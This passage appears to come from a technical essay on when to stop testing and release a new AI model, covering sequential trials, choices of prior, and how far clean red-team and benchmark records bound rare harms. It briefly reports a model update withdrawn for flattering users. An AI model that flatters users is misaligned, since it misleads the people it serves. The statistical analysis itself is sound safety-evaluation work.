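That last condition often fails. Jobjörnsson and Christensen assume that the horizon doesn't depend on which treatment is better, but point out that a much better treatment may be harder to replace. An AI model that is much better than its predecessor will probably stay in use longer and attract more users, while a bad one may lose users or be withdrawn.

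Suppose a better candidate would stay in use until week 52 and a worse one only until week 13. After one week of testing, if the candidate is better, users have already lost one week of the better model. If it is worse, releasing it now would give them 12 weeks of a worse model. By the balancing argument, the expected losses are equal when the probability that the candidate is worse is 1/13, or 7.7 percent. When either candidate would stay in use until week 26, that probability was 1/26, or 3.8 percent.

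The 52 weeks don't appear in this calculation, because a week's delay loses one week of the better model however long the model lasts afterwards. So early in a test, the relevant horizon for release is how long a *worse* candidate would stay in use. Averaging the two lifetimes would give 32.5 weeks and a balance of about 3 percent, which is too strict. If a better candidate would attract 20 percent more use, each week of delay loses more and the balance rises to about 9 percent. But people who switch from a competitor gain only the difference between the candidate and what they had before, so the developer shouldn't count them in full.

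Developers sometimes withdraw a bad model within days. OpenAI reversed the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 four days after announcing it. In June 2025 it rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

But people or monitoring tools noticed these faults quickly. At the release threshold in the 26-week example, if the candidate is worse, it is worse by only about half a minute a week on average. Nobody would withdraw a model for that, and few users would leave, so the ordinary horizon is about right for close decisions about average benefit. The shorter horizon applies to large and visible faults, but a test with thousands of people usually finds those before release unless they are rare.

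### Benefits that come later

Jobjörnsson and Christensen give a benefit to the last patient the same weight as a benefit to the first. They note that models in finance and health economics often discount later benefits, and that this choice can have a large effect on the best boundary. The effect can be large for a drug, because with an exponential horizon averaging ten years, a discount rate of 4 percent a year is equivalent to shortening the average to about 7.1 years. The trial should then stop on weaker evidence.

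For an AI model, the same discount rate shortens an average of 26 weeks to about 25.5, and the release threshold hardly changes. The uncertainty about the successor already has the effect of a much higher rate, because the exponential formula for *f* has exactly the form of a discount factor. With an average of 26 weeks, it reduces the value of later use by nearly 4 percent a week.

A developer can easily count the risk of obsolescence twice. Companies often use a high discount rate because a product may be obsolete before it pays off, but *f* already includes that possibility. Any further discount should reflect only a view that a benefit next month is worth less than the same benefit today. This matters little over a few months, unless the model causes harm that lasts long after people stop using it. A developer should then add up the harm for as long as it lasts, even if the model is retired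 after ten weeks.

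## Choosing a prior for how much better or worse the new model is

Most of the AI examples so far used a flat prior, which treats a gain of an hour a week as no less likely than a gain of a minute. A developer usually knows more than that. If its last few upgrades each saved users a minute or two a week, it would be very surprised to see the next one save an hour. A prior that isn't flat can put this knowledge into numbers. The choice of prior matters most in the first weeks of testing, when there are few results to outweigh it, and developers often decide whether to release the model then.

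### One line of algebra and one curve

Take the model with 100 million users again, with its 26-week horizon and a standard error of 1.2 minutes after one week. Suppose past upgrades gained users one minute a week on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes. A normal prior with these values carries as much weight as 0.36 weeks of testing, because 1.2²/2² = 0.36. If the candidate leads by two minutes after the first week, the posterior mean is

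$$\frac{0.36\times 1 + 1\times 2}{0.36+1} = 1.74 \text{ minutes},$$

and the posterior standard deviation is 1.2/√1.36 = 1.03 minutes. The chance that the candidate is worse is 4.6 percent. Because the prior is conjugate, the posterior is normal too, and the next week's update is the same line with 1.36 in place of 0.36 and 1.74 in place of 1.

The stopping boundary is just as easy to get because, as in the medical examples, one curve serves every normal prior. Jobjörnsson and Christensen show that this holds even when the prior mean isn't zero. The best forecast of the next posterior mean is always the current one, so the posterior mean has no drift. The prior affects only where it starts and how large its steps are, and rescaling adjusts for both. If the developer brings in new testers each week, it has so far collected 1.36/26.36, or 5.2 percent, of the total information, counting the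 prior. Chernoff's boundary for waiting users is about 1.35 posterior standard deviations at that point. The candidate is at 1.69, so the developer should release it.

The prior mean also matters when testing has to end on a fixed date. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (Goldberg and Johndrow, 2017) shows that with a symmetric prior centered on zero, the best choice is the option that is ahead, even slightly. A team that expected the candidate to be one minute worse, with the same spread of two minutes, would need it to lead by at least 0.36 minutes before choosing it.

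### What a normal prior assumes

A normal prior is symmetric around its mean. If the mean is a gain of one minute, a gain of seven minutes is as likely as a loss of five. This symmetry is doubtful for an AI upgrade, since a serious fault can waste far more of users' time than any improvement is likely to save.

A normal prior also makes very large effects extremely unlikely. In the example, a loss of nine minutes is five standard deviations from the mean, so a loss at least that large has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. A Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom and the same center and scale looks similar in the middle but has much heavier tails, and it gives such a loss a probability of nearly 2 percent. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (Pananos, 2026) describes the default prior at the software company Datadog, a normal distribution with a standard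 deviation of 5 percent. Large effects turn up more often than this prior predicts, sometimes in tests with fairly small standard errors.

Pananos suggests a mixture of several normal distributions. Each component gets the usual one-line update, and the results are averaged, with more weight on the components that predicted the data better. Suppose a team gives 90 percent weight to a normal prior with a standard deviation of one minute and 10 percent to one with a standard deviation of ten minutes, both centered on zero. After one week, a lead of two minutes shrinks to an estimate of 0.86, because it was probably luck. A lead of eight minutes shrinks only to 7.9, compared with 3.3 under the narrow component alone, because that component makes such a large lead very unlikely and so gets little weight.

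The standard boundary also assumes that the developer knows how much outcomes vary. With 10,000 testers and roughly normal outcomes, the developer can estimate the standard deviation to within about 1 percent, so this assumption rarely matters. It matters more when a few users can have extreme outcomes that never occur in the test.

### Solving the problem for any prior

The single curve works only for normal priors, but Jobjörnsson and Christensen also give a method for priors of any shape. They follow the trial as if the treatments were equal, so the results don't drift toward either one. They then weight each path the results could take by its probability under a particular true difference, divided by its probability under no difference. This avoids having to follow the trial separately for each possible true difference.

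In the trial with 20 patients, any particular sequence of three wins for A and one for B has probability 1/16 if the treatments are equal. If A wins each pair with probability ¾, the same sequence has probability 27/256, so its weight is 27/16. If B wins each pair with probability ¾, the weight is 3/16. The ratio of the two weights is 9 to 1, which gives the same odds as before for a lead of two.

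For normal outcomes, let *S* be the running total of the differences, scaled so that its variance at time *t* equals *t*. A path that has reached *x* at time *t* has the weight e^(δ*x* − δ²*t*/2) if the true difference is δ. Multiplying this by δ and averaging over the prior ν gives

$$h(t,x) = \int \delta\, e^{\delta x-\delta^2 t/2}\,\nu(d\delta).$$

This is the posterior mean multiplied by the average weight of the path. The best stopping time τ maximizes

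$$E\big[(N-\tau)\,|h(\tau,S_\tau)|\big],$$

where *S* now has no drift. When nearly everyone is waiting on the current model, |*h*| becomes *h* if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A computer can solve this backward from the horizon, as before. A different prior changes only *h*, so a team can reuse the same program for as many priors as it likes. For a mixture of normals, *h* is the weighted sum of the *h* for each component.

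### When the expected harm is infinite

Jobjörnsson and Christensen require the prior to have a finite mean, which some heavy-tailed distributions don't have. Suppose losses ten times as large are only ten times less likely. Losses between 1 and 10 minutes then contribute as much to the expected loss as those between 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000, and the total grows without limit. Before the test, every plan that might release the candidate has an infinite expected loss, so the calculation can't rank them.

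A developer can avoid this by setting a limit on the loss, but the answer then depends on the limit. In this example, raising the limit from a thousand to a million times the smallest loss roughly doubles the expected loss. The limit matters even more if the tail is heavier.

If outcomes are normally distributed, the posterior has a finite mean as soon as the first results arrive, even if the prior does not, because an enormous average effect would have shown up at once. But a harm that affects one user in ten million will probably not appear in a test with 10,000 people, and if it doesn't, the posterior for that harm has almost the same tail as the prior.

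### Two-point priors

A team that can't describe a whole distribution may still be able to name a difference worth acting on. It can then use a symmetric two-point prior, which assumes that the new model is equally likely to be better or worse by exactly that amount.

This works well for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model completes a task. Suppose one model completes 70 percent of tasks and the other 60 percent, independently of each other, and the team doesn't know which is which. Pairs in which both succeed or both fail don't change the odds. Each pair in which only the candidate succeeds multiplies the odds in its favor by (0.7 × 0.4)/(0.6 × 0.3), or 1.56, and each opposite pair divides them by the same number. If the candidate leads by ten such pairs, the odds are 83 to 1 in its favor, whether that took 30 pairs or 300. Simons (1986), in *Bayes Rules for a Clinical-Trials Model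 with Dichotomous Responses*, found that the best stopping rule can be described exactly or nearly exactly for symmetric two-point priors, but less precisely for other priors. Simons also describes a rule that, of all the symmetric Bayes rules, has the lowest chance of choosing the worse treatment, whatever the true success rates are. It should appeal to people who can't agree on a prior, though it probably requires longer trials.

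The weakness of a two-point prior is that the developer has to get the size of the difference right. In the earlier example with an exponential horizon, a developer who assumed a difference of one minute needed weekly leads totaling 2.6 minutes to stop testing. Assuming half a minute raises that total to 3.4 minutes, and assuming three minutes lowers it to 1.4. A developer who assumed three minutes would be 99.7 percent sure of being right after a first-week lead of 1.4 minutes, because the only alternative the prior allows is a three-minute deficit. With a flat prior, the same lead would make the developer only 88 percent sure.

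### Planning for the worst case

Someone who won't say which treatment is more likely to be better can use the maximin rule, the one with the best worst-case result. Jobjörnsson and Christensen find this rule for a difference of known size but unknown direction. It is the same rule that maximizes the average result under a symmetric two-point prior, which gives each direction probability one half. That rule treats both directions alike, so its worst case equals its average. Any other rule has an average no higher than this, and its worst case can't exceed its own average.

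This argument holds only if the two options are symmetric. When users already have the current model, a developer might measure gains and losses relative to it. Never releasing a new model then guarantees a change of zero, while any rule that might release one risks a loss. The maximin rule would therefore never release a new model, however good the evidence for it.

Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest expected regret, avoids this because holding back a better model also counts as a loss. But in a fixed trial with *n* patients on each treatment, the regret is at least *n* times the true difference, so it has no upper limit if the difference can be arbitrarily large. Colton, following Maurice, found that a fixed trial has no minimax solution unless doctors can say how large the difference might be. With a suitable limit, the minimax solution is to put 10.2 percent of patients on each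 treatment.

A sequential trial needs no such limit, because it ends sooner when the difference is larger. For the plan that stops at a fixed total lead, Colton's minimax solution is a lead of about 5,840 points in the example with a million patients. If one treatment is better by one point, reaching that lead takes about 5,840 pairs, while the optimal rule with a flat prior takes about 1,500. The longer trial protects against the plan's worst case, a difference of about 0.04 points, which is too small for most doctors to care about.

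An AI developer that decides once a week faces the same problem as in the fixed trial. If it releases without testing, the new model could be worse by any amount, and if it tests for even a week, waiting users could be missing a gain of any size. The developer has to assume some limit on the difference, so it might as well also say which differences are likely.

### Learning from earlier releases

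A long record of past tests is probably the best basis for a prior. Such a prior also helps correct for luck, since companies tend to launch changes that tested unusually well. According to Amazon's *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Bayesian estimates are accurate on average even for launched features if the prior is correct.

A wrong prior can produce worse estimates than no prior. In simulations reported in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), a correct prior gave estimates with a mean squared error of 0.0027. A misspecified prior, estimated from pooled data, gave 0.0104, while a conventional sequential test gave about 0.006. The false positive rate stayed under control, so someone who checked only that rate would have missed the problem.

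AI developers also have short records. A developer with eight comparable releases can estimate the standard deviation of their effects only to within about 25 percent, even if the effects are normally distributed. If a serious fault affects one release in a hundred, there is a 92 percent chance that none of the eight had it. Past releases can therefore help set the center and width of the prior, but they provide very little evidence about its tails. The record should also include candidates that the developer tested and held back, or the prior will be too favorable.

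### Heavy tails at Bing

Large technology companies have much longer records. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) use data from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to study how a company should divide its users among tests of many ideas. An early version of the paper, *A/B Testing* (2018), covers 1,466 tests with an average of 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which people found what they wanted. Most changes had almost no effect on it. The middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036 percent, but the largest was 1.5 percent, about 24 standard deviations from zero.

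They fitted a Student-t distribution to the true effects. Its degrees of freedom, α, measure how heavy the tails are, because the probability of an effect larger than *x* falls roughly as *x* to the power −α. For the main measure, α was 1.15. For another, it was 0.84, which is too low for the distribution to have a finite mean, and their theory doesn't cover that case.

The best size for a test depends on whether α is above or below 3. The noise in a test with *n* users is proportional to 1/√*n*, so the test can reliably pick out effects above some multiple of that. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the total value of effects above this size is proportional to

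$$n^{(\alpha-1)/2}.$$

If α is 1.3, testing two ideas, each on half the users, yields 1.8 times the gain of testing one idea on all of them. If α is 4, it yields 0.7 times as much, so a single large test is better. These figures hold for small tests. The early version estimates that at Bing, a test with a million users would capture 75 percent of the value of one with 20 million. Testing 20 percent more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the overall gain by about 18 percent.

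Heavy tails also change how much evidence an idea needs. A follow-up paper, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), reports that a Bing idea that costs nothing to adopt needs a lead of only 0.47 standard errors. If adopting it costs as much as a 0.01 percent gain is worth, the required lead rises to 2.39, because most small leads are luck and the expected gain is tiny. An AI developer whose customers must adjust their products for each new model could see a similar increase.

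### Heavy tails on the side of harm

The Bing results don't show that a developer who expects heavy tails can test its candidate briefly. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying them to very different settings. At Bing, a small test that misses a good idea leaves users with the page they already have, and there are hundreds of other ideas to try. A developer usually has one candidate, and if a brief test misses a serious harm, all its users are exposed to it.

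How many users an effect reaches matters as well as its direction. If the candidate wasted an hour of every user's time each week, a small test would reveal this as quickly as it would reveal a saving of an hour. The Bing analysis deals with average effects and assumes that each test measures the average with normally distributed error. That is reasonable for search results tested on millions of users, but much less so for a harm that falls on very few people.

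Suppose that each week the candidate makes one user in 50,000 lose 10,000 minutes, or about a week, for an average loss of 0.2 minutes per user. A one-week test with 5,000 people on the candidate has a 90 percent chance of including no such case. If it includes none, the developer will also underestimate the standard deviation, measuring 60 minutes when the true figure is about 75. A small test designed to find large gains mainly misses small gains, which are worth little, but here it would probably miss the largest losses.

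Standard ways of cleaning data can make this worse. Tripuraneni, Madeka and colleagues (2021), who study experiments in Amazon's supply chain, recommend aggressive downweighting and truncation to keep a few extreme values from dominating the result. This is sensible for estimating an average gain, but a team looking for rare harm would discard the cases it most needs to see.

The lesson from Bing does apply earlier in development, when a team is choosing among many small changes to a model and can drop any that fail. The team may then find more improvements by running several brief tests than by running one long test. The resulting version still needs its own tests for harm.

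### Trying three priors

A developer can find out how much the prior matters by recomputing the boundary under several priors. It should do this before the results arrive, so nobody can pick the prior that gives the answer they want. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) similarly argues that confirmatory trials need thresholds set in advance and simulations of how the design performs, even when the analysis is Bayesian.

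The table does this for the AI example after one week, using Chernoff's boundary and the single curve for normal priors. All leads are in minutes per user per week.

| Prior | Lead required | Chance the candidate is worse, at a lead of 2.0 | Decision at a lead of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.8 | 4.8% | Release |
| Past upgrades (mean 1, standard deviation 2) | 1.5 | 4.6% | Release |
| Skeptical (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 2.1 | 14% | Keep testing |

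A lead of 2.5 minutes would justify release under all three priors, and a lead of 1.2 minutes under none. At 2.0 minutes the skeptic would keep testing, but the disagreement hardly matters because, even under the skeptic's prior, a second week of testing that settled the question for certain would gain each user only about half a minute over the rest of the horizon.

The team can also find the prior standard deviation at which the decision changes. For a prior centered on zero, a lead of 2.0 is no longer enough when the standard deviation falls below about 1.3 minutes. People who disagree about the release can then argue about whether upgrades vary that little, and past releases give them some evidence. To see how much harm a wrong prior would do, the team can simulate the test many times, drawing the true differences from one prior and using the boundary from another.

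All three priors in the table are normal, so the developer should also try one that includes a harm the test can't detect. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the candidate has a slow-acting fault that will make users lose an average of 100 minutes a week. Under the prior from past upgrades, the expected benefit falls from 1.74 minutes to about 0.74, and releasing the candidate still looks worthwhile. If the chance is 2 percent, the expected benefit is about −0.26 minutes, and the developer should hold the candidate back. The developer can't tell which percentage is closer to the truth from eight past releases or another week of the same test, so it needs to test for the fault directly.

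## Rare and severe harms: what a clean record can show

Suppose the candidate model gives dangerously wrong advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. If 5,000 testers have ten conversations each in a week, there is a 61 percent chance that none of the 50,000 includes such advice. Even if one does, and someone loses 1,000 minutes as a result, the candidate's measured average falls by only 0.2 minutes, well within the test's standard error of 1.2. After release to 100 million users, the same fault would harm about 10,000 people a week.

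A developer who tests directly for a rare and severe harm will often find no cases. The developer then has to decide how much this clean record shows about the risk.

### The rule of three

If a harm occurs at rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would occur only 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

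$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 patients.

After 50,000 clean conversations, the bound is 6 in 100,000, which would still allow 60,000 cases a week among 100 million users. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean conversations.

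Using the upper bound as an estimate of the rate can make a serious problem seem less likely than it is. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) discusses a screening program for rare metabolic disorders that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. If the false-positive rate were at its upper bound of 3 in 13,000, the chance that she had the disorder would be 1.7 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses an average rate of 1 in 14,000, based on the record and medical advice, and gets 5.3 percent. The upper bound looked cautious but made the illness seem about a third as likely. A developer would make the same mistake by using the upper bound on a monitor's false-alarm rate to decide whether an alarm was real.

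*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying several bounds together also compounds their pessimism, making the result more pessimistic than the stated 5 percent implies.

### How much the prior contributes

The usual conjugate prior for a rate is the beta distribution. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, act like *a* earlier cases of harm and *b* earlier clean trials. After *n* more clean trials, the average rate is

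$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}.$$

A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, has *a* = *b* = 1 and gives 1/(*n* + 2). The Jeffreys prior, also common among people who claim no prior knowledge, has *a* = *b* = ½ and gives about half as much. After 50,000 clean conversations, the uniform prior gives an estimate of about 20,000 cases a week among 100 million users and the Jeffreys prior about 10,000, a difference due entirely to which statistical convention is used.

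A prior based on real knowledge can change the answer far more. Winkler and colleagues give the example of an X-ray contrast agent that causes serious reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, and a new agent that has caused none in 167 patients. With a uniform prior, the new agent's average rate is 0.59 percent, four times the old agent's rate. With a prior that is centered on the old rate and gives a 95 percent chance that the new rate is less than five times as high, the average is 0.022 percent, a seventh of the old rate. They prefer the second kind of prior because a uniform prior implies an even chance that a new agent harms more than half of all patients, which nobody really believes.

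That is sensible for a contrast agent, but a developer can't choose a favorable prior just because the neutral ones look silly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show how much of the final confidence has to come from the prior. For someone who starts from ignorance, a program that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again. If the requirement is a median of a million hours to the first failure and the test lasts a thousand hours, the assessor essentially has to believe before the test starts that the program meets the requirement.

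Some of that belief can come from past releases. If we again start from ignorance, and all *n* products of a method have met the standard, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. For a developer with eight releases that never showed the harm, the chance is 90 percent. Reaching 99 percent would take 98 such releases.

### Limits from safety-critical software

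Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants have worked with failure-free test records for decades. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a reactor's shutdown system that was supposed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. With a uniform prior, 4,602 simulated demands without a failure give 99 percent confidence that the system meets this requirement. If it fails once, the same confidence requires 6,635 demands in total.

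They don't think such a bound is a good target, because it leaves a 1 percent chance that the failure rate is higher, possibly much higher. They prefer to estimate the chance that the system will operate without failure in future. After 4,602 clean demands, the chance of no failure in the next 46 is 99 percent, but in the next 1,000 it is only 82 percent. This measure is much less reassuring for an AI model, which is used far more after release than in testing. With a uniform prior and 50,000 clean conversations, the chance of a billion more without a case is about 1 in 20,000.

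Some reliability requirements are far too strict for any test to verify. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

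AI developers have an easier task in one respect, because they can run conversations faster than people have them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and acknowledged that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. But they thought this shifted the doubt to the test itself, particularly to whether the software running it and judging the answers could be trusted. If an automated grader misses a fifth of harmful answers at random, a test that needed 300,000 trials now needs 375,000. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, people have to check hundreds of false alarms. A grader that never recognizes a certain kind of harm is a more serious problem, because more trials don't help.

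### How many clean trials justify a release

A decision also depends on what a mistake would cost. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for two possible harm rates, an unacceptable rate *p* and an acceptable one half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is its probability at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

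Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate, *O*, by Λ gives the posterior odds. If an unsafe release costs *L* times as much as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release the model only when

$$O\,\Lambda\,L \le 1, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \Lambda \le \frac{1}{L\,O}.$$

If the prior odds are even and an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, Λ has to fall to 1 percent. This takes 915 clean trials if the higher rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

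The number of trials needed is roughly 2 ln(*LO*)/*p*, so a harm ten times as rare takes ten times as many trials. Making the harm ten times as severe has a smaller effect. Raising the cost ratio from 100 to 1,000, for example, increases the number by only half. People who disagree about how bad a harm would be may still agree fairly closely on the size of the test, as long as they agree on how rare the harm might be.

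Kaur also compared eight public test suites, of 250 to 2,100 prompts each, against standards of this kind. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 has less than a 5 percent chance of a clean record over 299 independent trials, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the same standard requires about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the suites has. A model with that rate would have a clean record on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, 59 percent of the time.

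Comparing the harm rates of two models is harder than bounding the rate of one. Detecting a drop from 1 percent to 0.5 percent with 80 percent power takes about 3,700 prompts per model. The suites' power was between 15 and 59 percent.

This audit covers only the suites' size. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and the suites measure different things. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses harmless requests, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security-testing company that may benefit commercially from the finding that skilled testing can be more useful than large public benchmarks. But the calculations are easy to check, and the sample sizes are correct.

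A more serious weakness is the assumption that the higher rate is a disaster and half that rate is fine, when in practice half the rate causes half the harm. For many severe harms, it's more natural to ask whether the model has the fault at all.

### A worked example

Suppose a harm is either absent or occurs in one of every 10,000 uses. The developer thinks there is a 1% chance that it is present. If it is present, releasing the model would do 1,000 times as much damage as a safe release would do good.

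Without testing, the expected damage is about ten times the expected benefit, so the developer should not release. If the harm is absent, a clean record is certain. If it is present, the chance of *n* clean trials is 0.9999^*n*. Release breaks even when

$$\frac{1}{99}\times 0.9999^{n}\times 1{,}000 = 1,$$

which takes about 23,000 clean independent trials. The probability that the harm is present has then fallen from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

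By the rule of three, however, the 95 percent upper bound after 23,000 clean trials is still 1.3 in 10,000, above the rate in question. The release is justified partly by the prior, so the developer needs good grounds for it. Eight clean releases would support prior odds of only 1 to 9, and with those odds the developer would need about 47,000 trials. The table shows how the break-even number depends on the prior odds and the cost.

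| Cost of the harm, relative to the benefit of release | Odds 1 to 1 | Odds 1 to 99 | Odds 1 to 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 69,000 | 23,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 92,000 | 46,000 | 23,000 |

The developer should keep testing past the break-even point. After 23,000 clean trials, releasing the model is only about as good as never releasing it, and a little more testing would improve the outcome a lot. Suppose the developer can run 100,000 automated trials a week, and each week of delay loses 1/26 of the benefit. Testing should then continue until one more trial would reduce the expected damage by no more than the benefit lost to the added delay. That point comes after about 79,000 trials, or five and a half days. By then the developer has lost about 3 percent of the benefit to delay, and the expected damage has fallen to less than half a percent of the benefit. This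 applies the reasoning behind Anscombe's rule to the trade-off between users waiting for the model and everyone exposed to a bad release.

This example assumes that a safe model never produces the harm, so a single case at any point would settle the question. When the comparison is between two nonzero rates, one case can favor the lower rate. Kaur calculates that one harmful answer in a test of 520 prompts is evidence for a rate of 0.5 percent over a rate of 1 percent, since the higher rate would usually produce about five. That one answer does still prove that the model is capable of the harm.

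### Trials that repeat each other

All these numbers count independent trials. Test prompts often come in families, with many variations on one idea, and a model that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others too. The standard correction, which Kaur applies to AI tests, divides the number of prompts by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where *m* is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 23,000 trials in the worked example would then count as about 6,800, and the expected damage from release would be five times the benefit instead of equal to it.

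Adding more variations soon stops helping. With 100 families and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of trials can't exceed 1,000, even if the developer generates a million prompts. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most a developer can afford, and finds that a clean record of that size can't halve the odds of a harm rarer than about 1 in 72,000. A large developer could pay for many more trials, but would probably find it harder to think of enough different situations.

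The correction is only approximate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

Published results often omit what readers need to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of the 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Without it, readers can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

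The test prompts also have to resemble what users will ask, because a clean record puts an upper bound on the rate of harm only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that two sets of harmful requests had little in common with 9,089 real user queries. Such sets may still be useful, since they may resemble what attackers ask, but nobody can use them to estimate the rate of harm in ordinary use.

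### Sharper tests

A developer that has some idea where a harm will occur can bound its rate with far fewer trials than it would need if it sampled ordinary conversations at random. Suppose a harm arises only in questions about combining medicines, which make up one conversation in 1,000. After 300 clean trials of such questions, the upper bound on the rate among them is 1 in 100, so the bound for all conversations is 1 in 100,000. Random sampling would take 300,000 clean trials to establish the same bound. The calculation for all conversations depends on the assumption that the harm doesn't occur elsewhere.

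Skilled attackers can make a test even more informative. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a red-teaming campaign produces the harm if the model is unsafe, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). In Kaur's illustration, *q*₁ is 90 percent and *q*₀ is 10 percent, so a failed campaign divides the odds by nine. Doing the same with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean trials if the harm rate were 1 in 1,000 for an unsafe model and 1 in 2,000 for an acceptable one. If three such campaigns are run independently and all fail, they divide the odds by more than 700.

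A failed campaign is strong evidence that a model is acceptable only if campaigns fail much more often on acceptable models than on unsafe ones, even when they succeed on most unsafe models. If a campaign succeeds on 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, a failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1.5. The attackers' hundreds of attempts within one campaign count as a single trial, because each attempt builds on the one before.

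These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get. To measure *q*₁, a developer has to test a positive control, a model known to have the harm, and count how often the campaign finds the harm. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

### When the rate is unknown

The worked example assumed that the harm, if present, would occur at a rate of exactly one in 10,000 uses. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids such guesses. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic answer. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed an early version for experts who make a claim about software without being certain it is true.

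In the example, suppose the developer is willing to say only that the odds of the harm being present are 1 to 99, and that the damage is proportional to its rate, *p*. At 1 in 10,000 the damage is 1,000 times the benefit, so in general it is 10⁷*p* times the benefit. After *n* clean trials, the expected damage relative to the expected benefit is

$$\frac{1}{99}\times 10^{7}p\,(1-p)^{n}.$$

A very common harm would almost certainly have shown up in the test, and a very rare one would do little damage. The worst rate is in between, at about 1/*n*, where the expression equals roughly 10⁷/(99*en*), with *e* ≈ 2.718. That value falls to one after about 37,000 trials. The developer can therefore avoid assuming anything about the rate by running 14,000 more trials, which seems well worth doing when the trials are automated.

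Assuming less about the prior can greatly increase the number of clean demands required. With a uniform prior, it took 4,602 clean demands to reach the target of a 99 percent chance of surviving the next 46. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000. The worst prior that fits those probabilities requires 46,861 clean demands to reach the same target.

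The conservative method sometimes requires less testing than a conventional analysis because it can use evidence from before the test. For self-driving cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing (2020)* gives an example in which 69 million miles without a death are enough, compared with 275 million in a study by RAND, a research institute. But if there are 43 deaths, the conservative method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

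In some cases, no amount of testing is enough. In Salako and Muhammad's example, this happens after a single failure if the middle range extends above about 2 in 10,000. The assessor hasn't specified where in that range the failure rate might be, so in the worst case it is at the top, where the system can't meet the target.

### Stopping without releasing

In Anscombe's trial, the doctors stop testing when they choose a treatment for everyone else. But when developers test a model for a rare harm, deciding to stop testing is separate from deciding to release the model.

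Suppose the test in the worked example can't detect the harm at all, perhaps because the damage takes months to appear or occurs only when the model is connected to tools that the test leaves out. A clean record is then certain whether or not the harm is present, so the likelihood ratio is one. The odds are still 1 to 99 after a thousand trials or a billion, and the expected damage from release is still about ten times the benefit. The developer should not release the model, but should stop this test because it costs money and can't change the decision.

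A developer is more likely to be unsure whether its test works. If *u* is the chance that the test is blind to the harm, the probability of a clean record when the harm is present is

$$u+(1-u)(1-p)^{n}.$$

However large *n* is, this never falls below *u*, so a clean record can't reduce the odds by more than a factor of 1/*u*. In the worked example, the odds must fall by a factor of about ten. If there is a 5 percent chance that the test is blind, the developer needs about 30,000 clean trials instead of 23,000. If the chance is 10 percent, no number of trials is enough.

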